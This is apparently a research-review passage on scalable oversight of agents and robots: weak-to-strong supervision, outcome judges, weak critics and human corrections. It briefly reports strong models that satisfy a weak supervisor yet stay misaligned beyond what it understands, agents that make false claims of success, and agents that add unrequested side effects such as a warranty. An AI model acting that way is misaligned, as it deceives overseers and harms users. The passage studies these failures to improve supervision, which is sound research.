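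Salience is harder to judge. The one good intervention had a moderate effect on one task, and the usual measures either need correct labels or don't work for every model.

Neither explanation has yet accounted for the differences between Burns and colleagues' three text tasks, let alone those between modalities. Reward models might do badly because their teachers make errors that are easy to copy, such as preferring longer replies, but this is a guess. Researchers could test the role of errors directly with fairly little effort. They could take a photograph task and a text task with similar ceilings and the same number of classes, and give both the same share of wrong labels, once at random and once by a rule that the student can easily learn. If PGR still differed between the two tasks, the teacher's errors could not be the reason.

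## What this means for supervising agents and robots

People and weaker models already supervise agents whose work they can't fully check. An optimistic reading of the weak-to-strong experiments is that a capable model can already do the task, so supervision only has to bring out that ability, and the supervisor can be wrong fairly often. But most of the evidence comes from classifying single inputs, so a cautious developer would not conclude much from it about long sequences of actions, unfamiliar situations or rare but harmful mistakes.

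### Testing the two arguments

The optimistic argument works best for text. One method found by Wen and colleagues' AI agents barely used the weak labels and still recovered 93 percent of the gap. But such methods need a model whose knowledge is in a usable form, and a related method gave no measurable gain on a production model.

Robots often lack the knowledge in the first place. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes how a Siemens team adapted the pretrained policy π0.5 to one job, picking a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and tucking it into a box. The team recorded 2,535 episodes, about ten hours of data, but the success rate still fell short of expectations. The robot's operators had practised the task, and the team removed faulty recordings, so weak supervision was probably not the main problem. The team traced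 many failures to poor camera views. It had also given up on useful motions such as shaking the bag, partly because a policy without memory struggles to learn repetitive movements.

Students can do better on whole tasks in new surroundings than the cautious argument implies. OpenVLA succeeded in half of its attempts in an unfamiliar scene where the small policy that taught it almost always failed. However, that policy had made the training recordings in scenes it could handle. When a teacher has to label unfamiliar data, the student's gain can vanish, as it did on corrupted photographs. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) also cites work by Yang and colleagues in which strong models satisfied a weak supervisor on prompts the supervisor understood but remained misaligned on prompts it didn't. A test limited to what the supervisor understands would not detect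 this misalignment.

The cautious argument is right about rare harms. Suppose an agent does serious damage in 1 of every 2,000 attempts. A test of 500 attempts has a 78 percent chance of showing no such damage. A student that learned to avoid all of these accidents would raise the average success rate by only 0.05 percentage points, so PGR would barely change.

### Four kinds of feedback

The reliability of supervision also depends on what the supervisor has to judge.

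| Feedback | What the supervisor must be able to judge | Where errors enter |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on single actions | the right action in this situation | several actions may be good, and the student copies hesitation and slips |
| Preferences between trajectories | which of two attempts is better | both may be bad, and the verdict doesn't identify the step that mattered |
| Outcome checks | whether the end state meets the goal | hidden side effects, false claims of success, poor views of the result |
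| Critiques | what is missing, or which way to revise | bad advice can spoil a good answer, and someone has to filter it out |

Labeling single actions is hardest for a supervisor, who has to know what to do at every step. Comparing two attempts is easier. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), two people independently chose the better of two agent trajectories, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.71 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Robot reward models also seem to do better with pairs. The best small model in *TrustRoboReward* (2026) had a correlation of 0.55 with human ratings when it compared attempts and 0.42 when it scored them one at a time. Longer attempts are harder to judge, though. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that long coding sessions were exhausting to grade and easy to get wrong, although this was an informal impression.

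An outcome check requires only that the supervisor recognise success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the rate of false acceptance as

P(wrong and accepted) = P(wrong) × P(accepted | wrong)

The second factor varies widely between judges. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared automated judges with expert verdicts on 140 web tasks. The judge from an older benchmark, WebVoyager, accepted 45 percent of failed attempts and rejected 24 percent of successful ones. If half of an agent's attempts fail, 37 percent of those this judge accepts are failures, and a student trained on them would learn from those failures as if they were successes. Rosset and colleagues' own judge accepted only 1 percent of failures, which would reduce that share to about 1.5 percent. It also rejected about a third of the successes, but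 discarding good attempts usually does less damage than keeping bad ones. On a second set of tasks, it accepted 8 percent of failures, so about 10 percent of the attempts it accepted would be failures.

### Weak critics

Critiquing may be the least demanding form of supervision, because a critic can help with one correct observation that the stronger model can use, without having to get the whole answer right as a labeller must. Someone who can't solve a problem may still notice that the solution ignores a condition or skips a boundary case, and the stronger model can then work out the consequences.

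Jin and colleagues first tested this without any training. A strong model answered a question, a weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. They paired Phi-4-14B with a 3.8-billion-parameter critic on science questions (GPQA Diamond) and instruction following (IFEval), and Qwen3-8B with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic on 60 competition maths problems (AIME). The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly in one attempt, and the percentage with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts.

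| Test | One attempt, alone | One attempt, with critic | 16 attempts, alone | 16 attempts, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| Instructions | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 |
| Maths | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

With the maths critic's help, the stronger model solved two more problems out of 60, even though the critic could solve only 40 percent of them in one attempt. On science, the gain is 1.5 points with a single attempt and between 2.5 and 6.6 points with several. The science questions are multiple-choice, so a model that merely changes its answer more often is more likely to be right at least once.

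The comparison also lacks a run in which the strong model revises its answer without a critique. Jin and colleagues tried deliberately bad critiques, chosen where possible because they had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. With these, the 16-attempt score on instructions was still 88.0 percent, so about 10 of the 13 points gained there don't depend on good advice. A second look at the instructions may be enough to gain them. The content of the critiques mattered more on science, where bad ones gave 83.3 percent, slightly worse than none. The best ones gave 92.4 percent, but picking them required knowing the correct answers.

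To make the improvement permanent, Jin and colleagues train the strong model to answer as if it had already received the critique. They call the method on-policy critique distillation.

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each training question, and the weak model criticises each answer.
2. The strong model revises each answer in light of its critique. The critique survives only if the revised answer is correct and a second check, against a rubric, rates the critique as relevant and useful.
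3. A frozen copy of the strong model, which sees the critique, becomes the teacher. The student is the same model without the critique. Training moves the student's probabilities for each token of the original answer towards the teacher's.
4. The updated model writes new answers, with new mistakes, and the process repeats.

In symbols, step 3 minimises

Σ_t KL( π_student(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_frozen(· | x, f, y_<t) )

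where x is the question, f the critique and y_<t the answer up to token t. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the critique "you haven't checked the units" raises the probability that the next word is "however" from 0.05 to 0.30. The student learns to move from 0.05 towards 0.30 with no critique in front of it, and so becomes more likely to check the units unprompted.

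On instructions, the student's average accuracy rose from 61.6 to 68.7 percent and was still at that level when training ended. In the science test, a 4-billion-parameter student was trained on 129 questions with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic. Its accuracy on 121 other questions rose from 38.2 percent to a peak of 42.7 in the sixth round, about five more correct answers than at the start, then fell to 39.3 by the tenth, about one more than at the start. Identifying the sixth round as the best would require having the correct answers to the test questions.

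The filter is the biggest obstacle to using this method on tasks that nobody can check, because step 2 requires knowing which revised answers are correct. A developer who knows this could train the strong model directly on its own correct answers, without a critic. Jin and colleagues don't compare the two approaches. They also report no ceiling, so PGR can't be calculated.

A critic may also become less useful as the model it criticises gets stronger. In *Critique-RL* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter critic still improved a 72-billion-parameter model, but by less than it improved smaller ones, perhaps partly because the larger model had fewer mistakes to correct.

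### Software agents: familiar work, hidden effects

Pretraining text includes code, manuals and discussions of common errors, so it covers much of what a software agent does. This makes the optimistic argument more plausible for software agents than for robots. The harder problem is finding out what the agent did, since its actions can change files, databases and accounts that never appear on the screen.

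In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that inspected the state of the applications agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 completed computer tasks, while a language-model judge agreed on 95. The judge saw only part of the terminal and had to infer the rest. *MultiVerse* (2026) also found that model judges accepted claims without the evidence needed to check them, though in its sample judging errors raised the measured success rate by only about 2 points. Programs that inspect the system are preferable where they exist, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that benchmarks often give such programs access that a real deployment may not allow.

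A check can correctly confirm that an agent reached its goal and still miss damage elsewhere. An agent might buy the right product but add a warranty that nobody asked for. Rosset and colleagues therefore search each attempt separately for side effects, because a list of criteria written in advance can't cover every way to go wrong.

People also miss failures. On the second set of tasks in that study, annotators' chance-corrected agreement on whether an attempt had succeeded was only 0.53 to 0.57. After reading the automated judge's reasoning, they changed 16.6 percent of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. This suggests that critiques can help human supervisors as well as models, although some annotators may have just deferred to the judge.

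People seem to find narrower questions easier. In *PROBE* (2026), annotators decided whether an agent had broken a particular policy, and they disagreed on only one of about 200 cases. A language-model judge reported violations in 77 percent of the same cases, while the people reported them in 20 percent. So a question that people find clear may still be a poor one to delegate to a model.

### Robots: visible outcomes, scarce actions

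The end result of a robot's attempt is often visible. For *RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), people labeled what went wrong in simulated robot attempts, and two annotators agreed 92.5 percent of the time. A Gemini model agreed with the final human labels 82.2 percent of the time.

Automated judges can score much higher than this on data similar to their training data. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2 percent on new recordings of one robot model. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 50 percent. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 other models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, and the best averaged 77 percent. On assembly tasks that depend on whether two parts really touch, none exceeded 60 percent. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to predict success,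 a kind of consistent error that students learn.

These mistakes affect the robot's performance. In *Guardian* (2025), a specialised failure detector raised a robot's success rate on simulated tasks from 45 to 54 percent by checking its work, while a general model that couldn't tell success from failure made a real robot perform worse. Yet Guardian's detector had a balanced accuracy of only 63 percent across FailBench's sources.

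Outcome checks also don't supply the actions missing from robot data. To collect those actions, developers often let a person take over when the robot struggles, then train the robot on the person's corrections.

### How reliable are human corrections?

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. All eight had experience controlling robots remotely. They tended to step in after progress had stalled, not at the first bad action. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, and 30.1 percent of takeovers left the robot further from its goal.

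These figures depend on a model that estimates how quickly each action leads to success. That model learned from one trained policy, so it may undervalue the actions of a person who grasps the object from the other side. But the results are evidence against treating every correction as the right answer. Teegavarapu and colleagues instead give the robot a small reward for corrected actions while it practises, and also train it lightly to imitate them. A real two-armed robot trained this way put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts. With the same training but no reward for corrections, the robot never completed the task.

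Humanoid robots are harder to take over because the operator has to match the robot's whole posture. *ROVE* (2026) reports that even skilled operators hesitate or pull their hands back at first. On both tasks tested, a policy that imitated their interventions directly did worse than one trained only on demonstrations. Giving more weight to actions with a high estimated value worked much better. Over three rounds, success rose from 45 to 80 percent at erasing a whiteboard and from 57 to 87 percent at putting bread in a toaster. *BEE* (2026) points out that a correction may also be more reliable in some dimensions of the action than in others, so an operator might move the arm in the right direction but close the gripper too early.

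Showing people what a robot is about to do may help them supervise it. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, gave operators a headset that displays the next second and a half of planned movement, so they can step in before an error. Each rejected plan and the movement that replaced it form a preference pair. Across four real tasks, with five correction episodes per condition, average success was 70.3 percent for one type of policy and 76.9 percent for another, compared with 44.0 and 57.8 percent for HG-DAgger, an older method that imitates people's corrections. The new method changes both when people make corrections and how the policy learns from them, so these averages don't show which change matters more. It also assumes that the person's movement is better than the rejected plan, which Teegavarapu and colleagues' results suggest is often untrue.

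### A test for a warehouse robot

Suppose a company wants to use a large robot policy to move ordered goods from one bin to another. It has a small policy that works well on common goods, and it hopes the large policy can learn from the small one and do better. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) used a similar task with spoons, towels, scissors and batteries, so it is a useful model for a test before deployment.

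The company first needs reliable verdicts. Two experts independently judge each test attempt by watching several camera views and inspecting the bins, and a third settles disagreements. The company doesn't use these verdicts for training or for choosing between methods. To also learn how supervision works when supervisors can't see everything, it can train another student on feedback from people who see only one camera view and have the experts judge the result.

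The company then compares three policies on the same starting arrangements. The teacher is the small policy. The student is the large policy, trained on the teacher's recorded attempts. The ceiling is another copy of the large policy, trained on the same number of recordings by expert operators. If this copy does no better than the teacher, PGR is meaningless and the company needs better recordings. The score is the share of attempts that succeed, because even a low error rate per step can ruin a long task.

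All three policies face both familiar goods and conditions absent from the teacher's training, such as new packaging, poor light and crowded bins. Invented results for 1,000 attempts per policy in each condition might look like this:

| | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, familiar conditions | 80% | 88% | 92% | 0.67 |
| Success, new conditions | 50% | 62% | 80% | 0.40 |
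| Harmful errors, new conditions | 3 | 12 | 4 | – |

The student succeeds more often than its teacher in both conditions, but it causes four times as many harmful errors (12 versus 3). Luck alone would rarely produce a difference that large. It could happen if the teacher stops when an item is stuck and the student keeps pulling. On these results, the company shouldn't let the student handle new goods without further safeguards, even though its success rate and PGR look encouraging.

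The company has to define harm before the test. Arkhangelskiy separates merely slow attempts from failures that the robot can't recover from, such as losing an item outside the work area or triggering a safety stop. Zhao and colleagues record the type of failure, the unmet goal and any recovery separately. The company needs both distinctions, because a robot that drops a knife near someone's hand and then picks it up has completed the task but still done something dangerous.

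Arkhangelskiy estimates that detecting a 5-point difference in success rate takes 600 to 1,500 paired attempts per type of object, so a thousand attempts is a reasonable number. Detecting rare harms takes many more. If n attempts produce no harmful errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that harmful errors occur less than once in 10,000 attempts therefore takes about 30,000 attempts without one, or 250 hours at 30 seconds each. The company can find dangerous behaviour sooner by staging the situations it fears most, for example by putting a dummy hand in the bin. These trials show how the robot reacts to a hand, but the company still has to estimate how often a real hand will be in the bin.
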